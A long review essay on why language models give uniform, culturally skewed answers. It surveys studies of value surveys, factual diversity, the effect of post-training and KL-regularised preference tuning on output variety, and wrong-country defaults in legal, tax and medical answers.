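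Groups that are more religious than average may also be more respectful of authority, and a model could get both averages roughly right but miss that relationship. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reproduce such relationships, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They simulated ten groups, including Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. For every pair of questions, they calculated whether groups that scored high on one also scored high on the other, then compared the results with the real correlations.

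They tried two ways of making Phi-3, a small open model, answer as each group: a persona prompt, and extra training on posts from online forums where members of the group answer questions. The trained versions came closer to the real distribution of answers on individual questions, but the persona prompts were slightly better at reproducing the correlations. Neither method came close to the human pattern. With only ten groups, one unusual group can change many of the correlations, so the small difference between the methods matters less than how far both were from the human pattern.

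### Are the survey results stable?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that it makes little sense to describe a model as having a country's values if a trivial change to a question can make the model look more Japanese or more Brazilian. They tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions that people in 15 countries had already answered. They varied whether the options were in ascending or descending order, and whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of an option. Neither change affected the meaning of the question.

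The changes in format often had larger effects than real differences between countries. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. The format effect is half the gap between the average answers in two formats, when each format supplies half the answers, so an effect of 0.114 means the averages were about 0.23 apart. The two measures are comparable because half the gap between two numbers is their standard deviation. This doesn't show that models are less stable than people, because the format effects were compared with differences between countries, not with the effect of the same changes on human answers.

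Khan and colleagues report that how closely a model matched a culture on some issues did not reliably predict how closely it matched on others. Even optimised prompts did not make models answer like people from a particular culture. They also retested a finding by Mazeika and colleagues, who had made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. The main results of that study did not hold up once a model could answer that it was indifferent.

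This objection most weakens claims that a model's values match those of one country, because a different format could produce a different match. The finding that early models generally leaned towards Western populations is more credible, because Tao and Durmus reached it in separate studies. A model's exact position on a map of world cultures deserves little confidence.

Wang's result about country labels still holds, because it compares prompts that use the same format, and removing the label also made Llama less accurate on 25 of the 29 questions without reversed scales. But the direction of the ranking clearly depends on the format. The narrow spread between countries also holds, because Wang measured it one question at a time. The similar finding in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* is less certain. Scores for broad cultural dimensions usually combine several questions,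 and if a model misread the direction of some scales, the differences between countries would partly cancel out.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out that a model might endorse a value in a survey and then write text that reflects a different one. Stable survey answers would not solve this problem. Most people use models to write and explain things, so the variety of the text models produce matters more to them than the models' survey answers.

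### Facts about countries

The largest study of variety in factual answers is *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), which tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, the newest of which was GPT-5. The 155 topics ranged from nuclear weapons to K-pop and included at least ten for each of 12 countries, mostly historical events and public figures. The researchers asked about every topic in 200 ways, such as requesting an essay, so their results depend much less on a single prompt than those of the story study.

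A Llama model split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million separate claims. Software then put two claims in the same group if each implied the other. The researchers measured the variety of the claims with a formula that ecologists use to count species:

D = exp[−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + ... + pₘ ln pₘ)]

D, the effective number of different claims, is the exponential of the entropy, where each p is one group's share of all the claims. If one claim makes up half the total and five others make up a tenth each, D is about 4.5, not 6, because one claim dominates. The researchers also adjusted the sample sizes so that a model could not score higher just by producing more text.

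For comparison, they took up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic. The average diversity was 3,110 for the web pages and 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. GPT-5 was therefore about 16% less diverse than the web pages. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mistakenly gives this figure as 18.7%, which is how much more diverse the web pages were than GPT-5.

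Most models did much worse than GPT-5. The estimated average was about 940 when the models relied on what they had learned in training, less than a third of the figure for the web pages. It rose to about 1,600 when the researchers supplied passages from search results. Diversity has increased over time in every model family except Qwen, with especially large gains for Gemma 3 and GPT-5. The gap may therefore be smaller for models released in 2026.

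One person would hardly notice the gap, because few people read 40 web pages about a topic or ask a model about it in 200 ways. The gap matters more across a population, because many people who ask about the same topic will receive the same few claims.

Small models were more diverse than large ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models have memorised more and therefore repeat themselves. Small models may also make more mistakes, and this measure, like other measures of variety, doesn't check accuracy, so different mistakes count as different claims.

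Without search results, the diversity of claims was similar for most of the 12 countries. The United States, India, Russia, France and China were among the countries where supplying search results increased diversity most. The increase was larger where the search results were more diverse, with a correlation of 0.73. All the searches ran from the United States, so the results about some countries may have been poorer.

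Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims about local topics in eight countries with English Wikipedia and with Wikipedia in the local language. For five countries, the models gave a significantly wider range of claims that matched the English version than claims that matched the local one. The local version had no significant advantage for any country. Part of the gap could arise because English articles are longer and offer more claims to match.

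The researchers asked all the questions in English, which makes the result less surprising. It still matters for people who use English to ask about their own country, because they are more likely to get the account written by English-language editors than the one written by their compatriots. The study didn't test whether asking in the local language would produce the local account.

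## Why do models produce such uniform answers?

A model could lose variety at any stage from the text it learns from to the reply a user reads. More than one cause could apply at once. Some would explain why a particular answer is the most common, and others why the other answers nearly disappear.

### The text models learn from

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) point out in their review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that pre-training text often over-represents dominant languages, cultures and ideologies. It is therefore not a fair sample of what people think. This fits the finding that early models' default answers were closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

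Sourati and colleagues also attribute uniformity to next-token prediction, which they think favours probable continuations and smooths over outliers. This part of their argument is weaker, because a model's score in pre-training depends on the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and it scores best by matching the real frequencies. If 5% of the texts on a subject express some view, a model does better by giving that view a probability of 5% than by ignoring it. A model that learned its training text perfectly would favour the majority view but still produce the others as often as people wrote them. In practice, a model probably learns rare views less well, because it sees fewer examples of them.

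Who wrote the training text may also matter. A blind person reviewing a restaurant may never mention being blind, whereas a text containing the phrase "a blind man" is often about blindness, and its author may well be sighted. When a model is told to answer as a blind person, it may draw mainly on texts that mention blindness. This would explain why GPT-4's persona with impaired vision brought up eyesight when asked about immigration, and why models' answers often resembled outsiders' guesses. In another study, training a small model on forum posts by members of each group brought it closer to the groups' real answers on individual questions.

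But models' answers also resembled outsiders' guesses about White people, and outsiders are unlikely to have written most of the text about White Americans. Perhaps any text that names a group is unusual, whoever wrote it. None of these studies traced a model's answer to particular training texts, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Learning from example replies

Between pre-training and preference tuning, developers usually train a model to imitate example replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Other models often write the examples, so a new model may learn the habits of a few older ones.

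In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much variety was left after each stage of training in the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model whose developer released a copy from every stage. Each copy gave 16 replies to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, across 15 tasks. They measured variety as the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the embeddings of two replies. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

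| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think version, which reasons before it answers, lost most of its variety before preference tuning began. Its 2.3 million training examples came from only two models. The Instruct version started from Think's supervised stage and learned from a wider range of sources. It regained some variety, then lost much of it again in preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affect when a model loses variety more than how much variety it ends up with. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only two versions, one built on the other.

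RL-Zero went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and receives a score for each. It kept nearly all its variety but was much less accurate than Think. On a set of school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models got 50% to 61% right, compared with 93% for Think.

The tuned models lost variety of meaning, while their variety of wording stayed the same or increased. Some of the loss was an improvement, because it came from giving fewer wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming tasks, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. The Think version lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, where there is often no wrong answer to remove.

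A model can also learn a specific habit from its training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. This evidence is unusually direct because it identifies the texts responsible.

### How preference tuning enlarges a majority

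For preference tuning, raters compare pairs of replies to the same prompt. The developer then trains a reward model, which gives every reply y a score r(y), so that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r(A) − r(B))])

The developer trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by a number β. If π₀(y) is the reference model's probability for a reply and π(y) is the tuned model's, the aim is to maximise

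Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the solution step by step. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β(ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every reply, rearranging gives

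π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The tuned model therefore keeps the reference model's probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, and the reference model also gives A 60% of the time. The reward gap that reproduces the raters' choices is ln(0.6/0.4), which is ln 1.5 or about 0.405. With β at 0.1, the odds of A against B become

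1.5 × exp(0.405/0.1) = 1.5 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 86.5

The tuned model gives A about 99% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred B. Even if the reference model had given B 60% of the time, the tuned model would still give A 97.5% of the time.

The value of β matters much more. With β at 1, the tuned model in the first example would give A 69% of the time. With β at 0.05, it would give B about once in 5,000 replies. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used this lower value. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) considers two replies that the reference model is equally likely to give. If their rewards differ by 0.1 and β is 0.001, which the paper calls a commonly used value, the higher-reward reply becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

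Pooling the ratings causes the problem in this example. The reward model learns that A usually wins, but not who preferred B. If most of the people who preferred B belong to one group, that group's favourite answer nearly disappears for everyone, including the group's own members. Equal rewards for A and B would stop this, but would only preserve the reference model's proportions. GX-Chen and colleagues show that an answer that was rare in the reference model then stays rare relative to the other, whatever the value of β.

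The calculation assumes that raters' choices follow the formula above, with one reward function shared by all raters, and that A and B are the only likely replies. The rewards must stay on the same scale, because doubling them has the same effect as halving β. Training must reach the optimum, and the software must sample at a temperature of 1. Some developers use no KL penalty in reinforcement learning, as in the final stage of Olmo 3, so the calculation doesn't apply to that stage.

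Outputs may be even narrower if a model can't represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only distinguish valid answers from invalid ones. A model can easily learn to repeat one valid answer, but it may be unable to cover all of them without sometimes giving an invalid one. When β is small, training puts more weight on avoiding invalid answers than on staying close to the reference model, so it favours repetition.

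According to the formula, a larger β should keep the tuned model closer to the reference model and so preserve more variety, but when Kirk and colleagues increased β, the replies to each prompt became less varied. They don't explain why. The formula describes what the training objective rewards, but it is evidently a poor predictor of what a particular training run will do.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

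Raters may prefer familiar text even when it is no better. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this on HelpSteer, a set of replies that people had rated for both correctness and helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness, and used the probability that a base model gave to each reply as a measure of how typical its text was. They then modelled the helpfulness ratings as

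r(y) = true quality + α ln π₀(y)

A positive α means that raters reward typical text. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07. When we put this reward into the formula for the optimum, the probabilities of equally good replies become

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β)

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature. With an exponent of 5, a 60 to 40 split between two replies becomes 88 to 12, even if the replies are equally good.

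Zhang and colleagues call this bias a fundamental cause of lost variety. The bias looks real, but its size is uncertain. Two equally correct replies can differ in quality, and the more predictable one may simply be clearer. The published α also can't go straight into the formula, because they estimated it from the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For a reply of 200 tokens and a β of 0.1, using the published α unchanged gives an exponent of 6.7, while dividing it by 200 first gives 1.03.

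Their own measurements also suggest that other causes matter more. When they had versions of Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, continue poems, diversity was 45.4% in the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning. About 70% of the loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning, before any rater's preference could have affected the model through a reward.

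### Models before and after alignment

Kirk and colleagues ran one of the first careful tests of how preference tuning and similar methods, which researchers often call "alignment", affect variety. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first on example summaries and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference tuning. For each of 500 posts, they compared 16 summaries from each version. After RLHF, the summaries were much less varied in wording and meaning, but a test for logical contradictions between them showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in initial experiments on following general instructions, though they suspected that their measures worked badly on long replies.

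*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) measures differences between simulated people in five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, with one aligned model in each pair. In one task, 150 simulated people each named a colour twice for each of 199 words. The diversity score is high if two people's colours differ much more than one person's two answers do. Real people scored 15.8, and no model came close. In a regression, alignment lowered the score by 0.495 on average, which is only about 3% of the human score if the units are the same.

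The second task asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. From the answers, the researchers estimated the probability that a population has more than one concept of each word. For real people, it was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Alignment lowered the probability by 0.079, a more noticeable effect. The Gemma models were an exception in some conditions, where the aligned version was at least as varied as the unaligned one.

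Both results suggest that alignment reduces variety, but that much of the gap between models and people exists without it. They provide less evidence about human raters than the paper implies, because four of the five pairs used feedback from AI and the fifth had no usable baseline. The fifth pair compared Llama 2 with a version trained on human preferences, but the researchers had to exclude Llama 2 from both analyses because it gave too many invalid answers.

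Models don't always lose variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be more varied than the text they are supposed to match, depending on the model and dataset. It also cites earlier work in which some model families lost most variety in supervised fine-tuning and others in preference tuning. A fault found in one tuned model may therefore not be present in others, including newer ones.

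### Do the sampling settings matter?

The top p setting, like a low temperature, can hide variety a model has learned. Suppose three one-word answers have probabilities of 0.55, 0.37 and 0.08, and top p is 0.9. The first two already add up to 0.92, so the third never appears. A view held by 8% of people would be missing from the replies even though the model had learned it correctly.

This can't be the whole explanation, because changing the settings restores little of the variety. In the colour task, adding text before the question (a persona, an unrelated passage or scrambled words) increased diversity more than raising the temperature. Changing the temperature also didn't remove the flattening in earlier survey tests. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), the failure is already visible in the scores from which a model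 computes its token probabilities, before any sampling.

### The same answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied repetition on a larger scale in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,000 real requests with no single right answer, such as for stories and slogans, and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. The detailed results cover 25 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

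In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's replies to a request was above 0.8. Replies to randomly chosen requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but this only gives a sense of the scale, since replies to the same request share a subject. With a sampling method designed to increase variety, at a temperature of 2, 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

Different models also gave similar replies, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the 1,250 replies fell into two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Two Qwen models produced identical mottos for a self-help page. Many people would probably compare time to a river too, but the study didn't include human replies to the same requests, so it doesn't show how much more varied they would have been.

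Different models often give the same answers, which suggests shared influences, such as the same web text, examples written by the same models, or raters with similar tastes. If each model lost its variety through accidents of its own training, we would expect the most common answers to differ between models. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and synthetic text as possible causes but leave the question open.

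They also collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each reply or pair of replies. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less closely when people rated the replies about equally or disagreed with each other. Some of this drop is unavoidable. When the average ratings are almost the same, small errors can change their order, so even a good reward model will show a weak correlation.

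Reward model errors could have large effects in training. If people like two replies equally but a reward model scores one 0.3 higher, the optimal policy with a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.1 makes that reply about 20 times more likely relative to the other than it was before training. Training can therefore make an answer rare even when people like it as much as the alternative.

### Does tuning cause the differences between groups?

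Comparisons of models before and after tuning show that tuning often reduces variety. They don't show that tuning makes models exaggerate differences between groups, or describe some groups as more alike than others. Karouzos and colleagues say their measures can't determine which perspectives a model loses. Murthy and colleagues used personas but measured the diversity of the whole simulated population, not of separate groups.

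In theory, tuning could either exaggerate or erase group differences. Suppose a reference model says "yes" 60% of the time for conservative personas and 40% of the time for liberal ones. If raters have no preference between "yes" and "no" but like typical text, an exponent of 5 changes these figures to 88% and 12%. With equal numbers in each group, R-squared rises from 0.04 to 0.59, so tuning has greatly exaggerated a small difference. If 60% of raters instead prefer "yes" for every persona, the earlier example applies, and the difference almost disappears: the model says "yes" 99% of the time for conservatives and 97.5% for liberals. This could help explain why the same model exaggerates group differences on some topics and erases them on others, but it is only a calculation. A direct test would give the same personas to a model before and after tuning, then compare both sets of answers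 with a real survey.

There is little direct evidence on where group bias comes from, but it suggests that much of the bias comes from pre-training. Barnhart et al. (2024), in *Aligning to What?*, applied three preference-tuning methods to Llama 3 8B and tested it for open and hidden bias against African Americans. In most cases, the bias stayed about the same as in the base model or got worse. They measured prejudice rather than how varied the model's descriptions were, so the result may not apply to homogeneity bias. As the tests of next-word probabilities showed, narrower word choice doesn't explain homogeneity bias well.

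## When does a uniform answer serve the person asking less well?

If a thousand people ask a model for 17 times 24, all of them should get 408, so a low diversity score doesn't by itself show that a model is less useful.

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that researchers should decide what ought to vary before they measure whether it does. A model asked for jokes should not always tell a knock-knock joke, but a model solving a mathematics problem should vary at most its method, not its answer. Their measure, functional diversity, counts two answers as different only if a user would see them as meaningfully different for that request.

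The researchers sorted requests into eight kinds and collected five answers to each of 344 prompts. The table shows how many of Claude Sonnet 4's five answers, on average, were functionally different. For the "separate" column, the model answered the same prompt five times. For the next column, the researchers kept asking for "a different response". For the last, they also specified what should differ.

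| Kind of request | Example | What may differ | Separate | Asked for a different response | Told what should differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer | 1.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | The option | 2.1 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
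| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Practical or design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The solution or method | 1.4 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Information about the world | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Plot, tone, genre and so on | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint | 1.3 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

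In the method behind the last column, the model first classifies the request, which Claude Sonnet 4 did correctly 86% of the time. The software then adds an instruction for that type of request. For example, the instruction for a riddle is to change its tone, genre or structure, while the instruction for a question with one correct answer is to keep the answer the same.

The results are good, but the test favours the method. Three language models judged whether answers differed, using nearly the same definitions as the instructions given to Claude. It isn't surprising that they found more differences, since Claude had been told what they would look for.

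A small user study supports the definitions. Twenty-two professional data labellers marked 105 pairs of GPT-4o's answers as "same" or "different". Half received only the general definition of functional diversity, while the other half also learned what should differ for each kind of request. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90, so the taxonomy mostly matches what people already count as a difference. Embedding distance correlated with the labellers' verdicts at 0.78 overall, but at only 0.43 on questions with one correct answer.

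The labellers agreed least about creative writing, where any two gave the same verdict about 74% of the time. They also judged answers to other people's requests, and nobody asked them which answer was better. The study therefore shows that people can recognise a meaningful difference, but not that they benefit from one.

### Variety and fit

For questions with one correct answer, variety is usually a sign of error. GPT-4o gave an average of 2.1 different answers per question of this kind at a temperature of 1, mainly because the researchers had chosen hard questions. When asked which project won the 2014 ACM Software System Award, it answered Apache Hadoop in one reply and Eclipse in another. Both were wrong, as the award went to Mach, an operating system kernel. Telling a model to keep its answer the same would remove the disagreement, but repeating a wrong answer would be no more useful.

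Variety doesn't necessarily help with open questions either, because most people ask only once. In one prompt from the collection, a parent asked for a single name for an Indian son because several options made them anxious. One reply suggested Kabir and another Rohan. If every parent got Kabir, the name would become very common, but this parent has no obvious reason to prefer a model that picks names at random. A uniform answer serves the person asking less well when the best answer depends on something about them that the model has ignored.

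The same answer can also suit different people. Dhingra distinguishes variety between replies from variety within one reply, and reports that current models tend to favour a single reply that combines several perspectives. A model asked who was president of the United States in 2025 could say that it was Joe Biden until 20 January and Donald Trump afterwards. That reply would be right whichever date the person asking had in mind.

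### Which country's rules?

Questions about tax or employment have a correct answer for each country, though they often appear to have only one. They don't fit neatly into the taxonomy, because someone who wants the name of a Spanish-speaking country can use any correct answer, but someone who asks when to file a tax return needs the deadline where they live.

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested whose rules models describe when a question doesn't name a country. They wrote 60 short prompts, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese. They gave these to seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat. Four of the models came from American developers and three from Chinese ones. Each model answered with no added instruction, when told to be helpful and concise, and when told to give only its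 single best answer. A bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 replies by whose rules they described. A second person relabelled 150 of them and agreed 83% of the time.

When the models had to give a single answer, they assumed US rules for 74.5% of the English prompts and Chinese rules for 53.3% of the Chinese ones. The prompt's language mattered much more than the developer's country. The Chinese models assumed US rules for 81% of the English prompts in this condition, and the American models almost never assumed them for the Chinese prompts.

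The instruction to give one answer is artificial, and it affected the English replies much more than the Chinese ones. The published figures imply that, with no added instruction, about 24% of the replies to English prompts described only US rules, while 46% compared several countries. For Chinese prompts, about 51% of the replies still described only Chinese rules, and 12% compared countries. In ordinary use, then, someone asking in English is much more likely to learn that the rules vary than someone asking in Chinese.

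It is a serious problem for migrants when a model assumes their country from the language they write in. Suppose someone who has moved from Shanghai to Chicago asks in Chinese about overtime pay. With no added instruction, only about 1% of the replies to Chinese prompts described US rules alone. The person will probably notice the mistake if the reply names a Chinese ministry, but they may not if it gives only a rate of pay or a number of days, and they could miss money they are owed.

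A Canadian who asks about tax in English may find the mistake even harder to spot, because the Canadian and US tax systems share much of their vocabulary. Wang and Suresh cite a report in *CanadianSME*, a business magazine, about accountants who had to correct AI-generated advice that applied US rules to Canadian taxpayers. The report shows that such mistakes reach real people, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

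Wang and Suresh measured only what the models wrote, and they point out that they don't know whether users would notice that an answer was for the wrong country, trust it or act on it. Their prompts were also bare noun phrases, whereas a real person might mention a city or an employer. A service that stores the user's location might also avoid the mistake. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often people get the wrong country's rules.

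They recommend that a model treat everyone the same way, by asking which country the person means or stating at the start which country its answer covers. Asking adds a step to the conversation, but that is a minor inconvenience compared with getting an answer based on the wrong country's tax law.

Naming the place, however, does not guarantee a good answer. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 everyday legal problems from Reddit and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked three leading models from late 2024 to answer, cite a law and summarise it. Lawyers who checked the citations and summaries found errors in 45% of the replies for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney.

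Some of these errors wouldn't matter to the person asking. One reply correctly told a Los Angeles tenant that the landlord had 21 days to return a deposit, but cited the wrong subsection. Counting only major errors widens the gap, with 24% for Los Angeles, 37% for London and 46% for Sydney. The models cited the tenancy act of New South Wales, Sydney's state, 32 times and made an error every time. They did better with Australia's national employment act, where 39% of the replies contained errors. Curran and colleagues suspect that less text about state laws was available for training. The models are now two years old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

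Curran and colleagues also asked every question ten times. The more often a model repeated its most common response, the less likely that response was to contain an error. An instruction to keep the answer the same could therefore hide variation that would have warned the user of a possible legal error.

### Should medical answers differ by language?

People agree that a Canadian needs Canadian tax rules, but they disagree about whether medical answers should also vary. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, reviewed the arguments over whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it to the culture of each language's speakers.

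The argument for consistency is that a drug works the same way whatever language the patient speaks, and wrong information can kill. If a model answers differently in Hindi and English, the most likely reason may be that it can draw on less knowledge in Hindi. Bui and colleagues cite a study by Xu and Hu in which GPT-4o and Qwen3 underestimated the severity of depression when working in Chinese rather than English, a difference that probably doesn't benefit any Chinese patient. Other researchers added a patient's demographic details to questions whose answers shouldn't depend on them, and the models' answers often changed, which is a problem for equal treatment as well as accuracy.

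Supporters of adaptation reply that medical guidelines differ between countries even when doctors have the same evidence. The American guideline for deciding who needs osteoporosis treatment combines bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables. German-speaking countries use a calculator with around 50 variables in addition to bone density, age and gender. A patient in Berlin therefore needs an answer that fits what doctors there will do.

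A uniform standard can also penalise good answers. Dey and colleagues studied a chatbot that gives Indian women information about sexual and reproductive health, and scored it with HealthBench, a widely used test of medical answers. Answers lost marks when they gave dietary advice suited to India that didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States, or when they gave advice about breastfeeding that left out US federal law.

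Other arguments for adaptation are less convincing. *Africa Health Check*, another study in the review, criticises models for defaulting to Western treatments when roughly 80% of Africans rely on traditional herbal medicine for primary care. Patients would benefit from a model that knows about these remedies, partly because some may interact with prescription drugs. But a remedy's popularity doesn't show that it works, and a model that recommended an ineffective one because it was customary would serve the patient badly.

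Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States and found no consensus. On average across the three countries, 54% of medical professionals and 61% of researchers who work on language technology preferred consistency, but only 19% of anthropologists did. Among medical professionals, the share was 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States.

The difference between Germany and the United States was statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.02 by my calculation from the rounded shares.

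That is only suggestive, because the comparison covers three pairs of countries. Bui and colleagues think American medicine may pay more attention to cultural differences, and they found that the share of medical papers dealing with culture was highest in the United States and lowest in Germany. But three countries would rank in the same order on two unrelated measures one time in six by chance.

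The wording of the survey may have created some of the disagreement. Respondents could say that answers should ignore language, or that they should reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with it. They could also choose "other", but the researchers assigned those replies to one of the two positions where possible and excluded the rest. Neither position suits someone who thinks that drug doses should be the same everywhere but screening advice should follow local guidelines, or someone who wants answers to depend on where patients live rather than which language they speak. A Spanish speaker in Texas needs to know what American clinics offer, and an answer adapted to Spain would repeat the mistake that models make with legal questions.

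Most medical questions probably need both consistency and variety. Dhingra's example is someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The facts about drug interactions and dangerous doses should be the same for everybody, but the reply should offer a range of treatments, such as medicines and therapy. Bui and colleagues found no test that separates the parts of an answer that should stay fixed from those that may change, and no study of whether patients do better with consistent or adapted answers.

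### The right tone

The appropriate tone for an answer can vary by country even when the content stays the same. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, tested whether models can identify which tone suits which country. They combined six situations, such as offering food or discussing achievements, with eight relationships, such as boss and employee, to make 48 short conversations. Each had five possible replies that gave the same message in different styles. For example, a friend who had failed an exam could describe their new study routine proudly, neutrally or humbly.

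Three people from each of eight countries chose the most appropriate reply to each conversation, and the researchers turned their choices into a range of acceptable replies. They then asked five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to choose a reply for each country. The models chose an acceptable one 64% of the time for both America and the Netherlands, but 52% for Japan and 49% for India.

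The gap between America and India is about seven conversations out of 48, and three people can't represent the manners of India. Some of the gap between countries could also reflect how much the annotators agreed, because when the three disagreed, a wider range of replies was acceptable and the question was easier. A model that picked at random would be right 20% of the time if one reply was acceptable, and 60% of the time if three were.

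The test also named the country each time, so it measured models' knowledge of local manners, not whether they use the same tone with everyone by default. Jain and colleagues' measure would miss much of this sameness in tone because it treats two pieces of advice as equivalent if they express the same viewpoint in different words. A blunt reply and a tactful one may not be equally useful to someone writing to their boss.

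### Evidence from users

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that uniform answers leave some people less satisfied. The researchers asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from five countries, which replies to everyday prompts they preferred. The replies differed along two dimensions of cultural values taken from the World Values Survey. People in all five countries disagreed considerably, but the replies of 21 language models all matched the same 41% of people's preferences. People with other preferences would have gained little by switching between these models.

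People of different ages also prefer different models. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked to two anonymous models at once, on a topic of their choice, and picked the better one. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British people aged 18 to 34 but tenth among those aged 55 and over. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also reports substantial differences between groups in a large collection of votes from the website LMArena.

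These rankings show that groups differ in what they like, but not that uniform answers are the cause. Many of the lower-ranked models were nearly tied, so a small difference in votes could move one several places. A ranking also can't show whether older people were less satisfied overall, only which models they liked best.

Users may want a choice of style more than automatic adaptation. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans wanted at least the option of using African American English with AI tools. They often judged models' attempts at it to sound more heavily African American than the transcribed speech of real Black Americans. A model that switched to this style whenever it guessed a user was Black could easily produce a caricature.

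Some studies find no sign that a shared tool serves groups unequally. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) tested a chatbot that screens people for depression with a standard questionnaire. Users' ratings did not differ significantly by age, gender or ethnicity, though the study could have missed a real difference in how well the chatbot served them. We would also expect uniformity to do little harm here, because a standard questionnaire should ask everyone the same questions.

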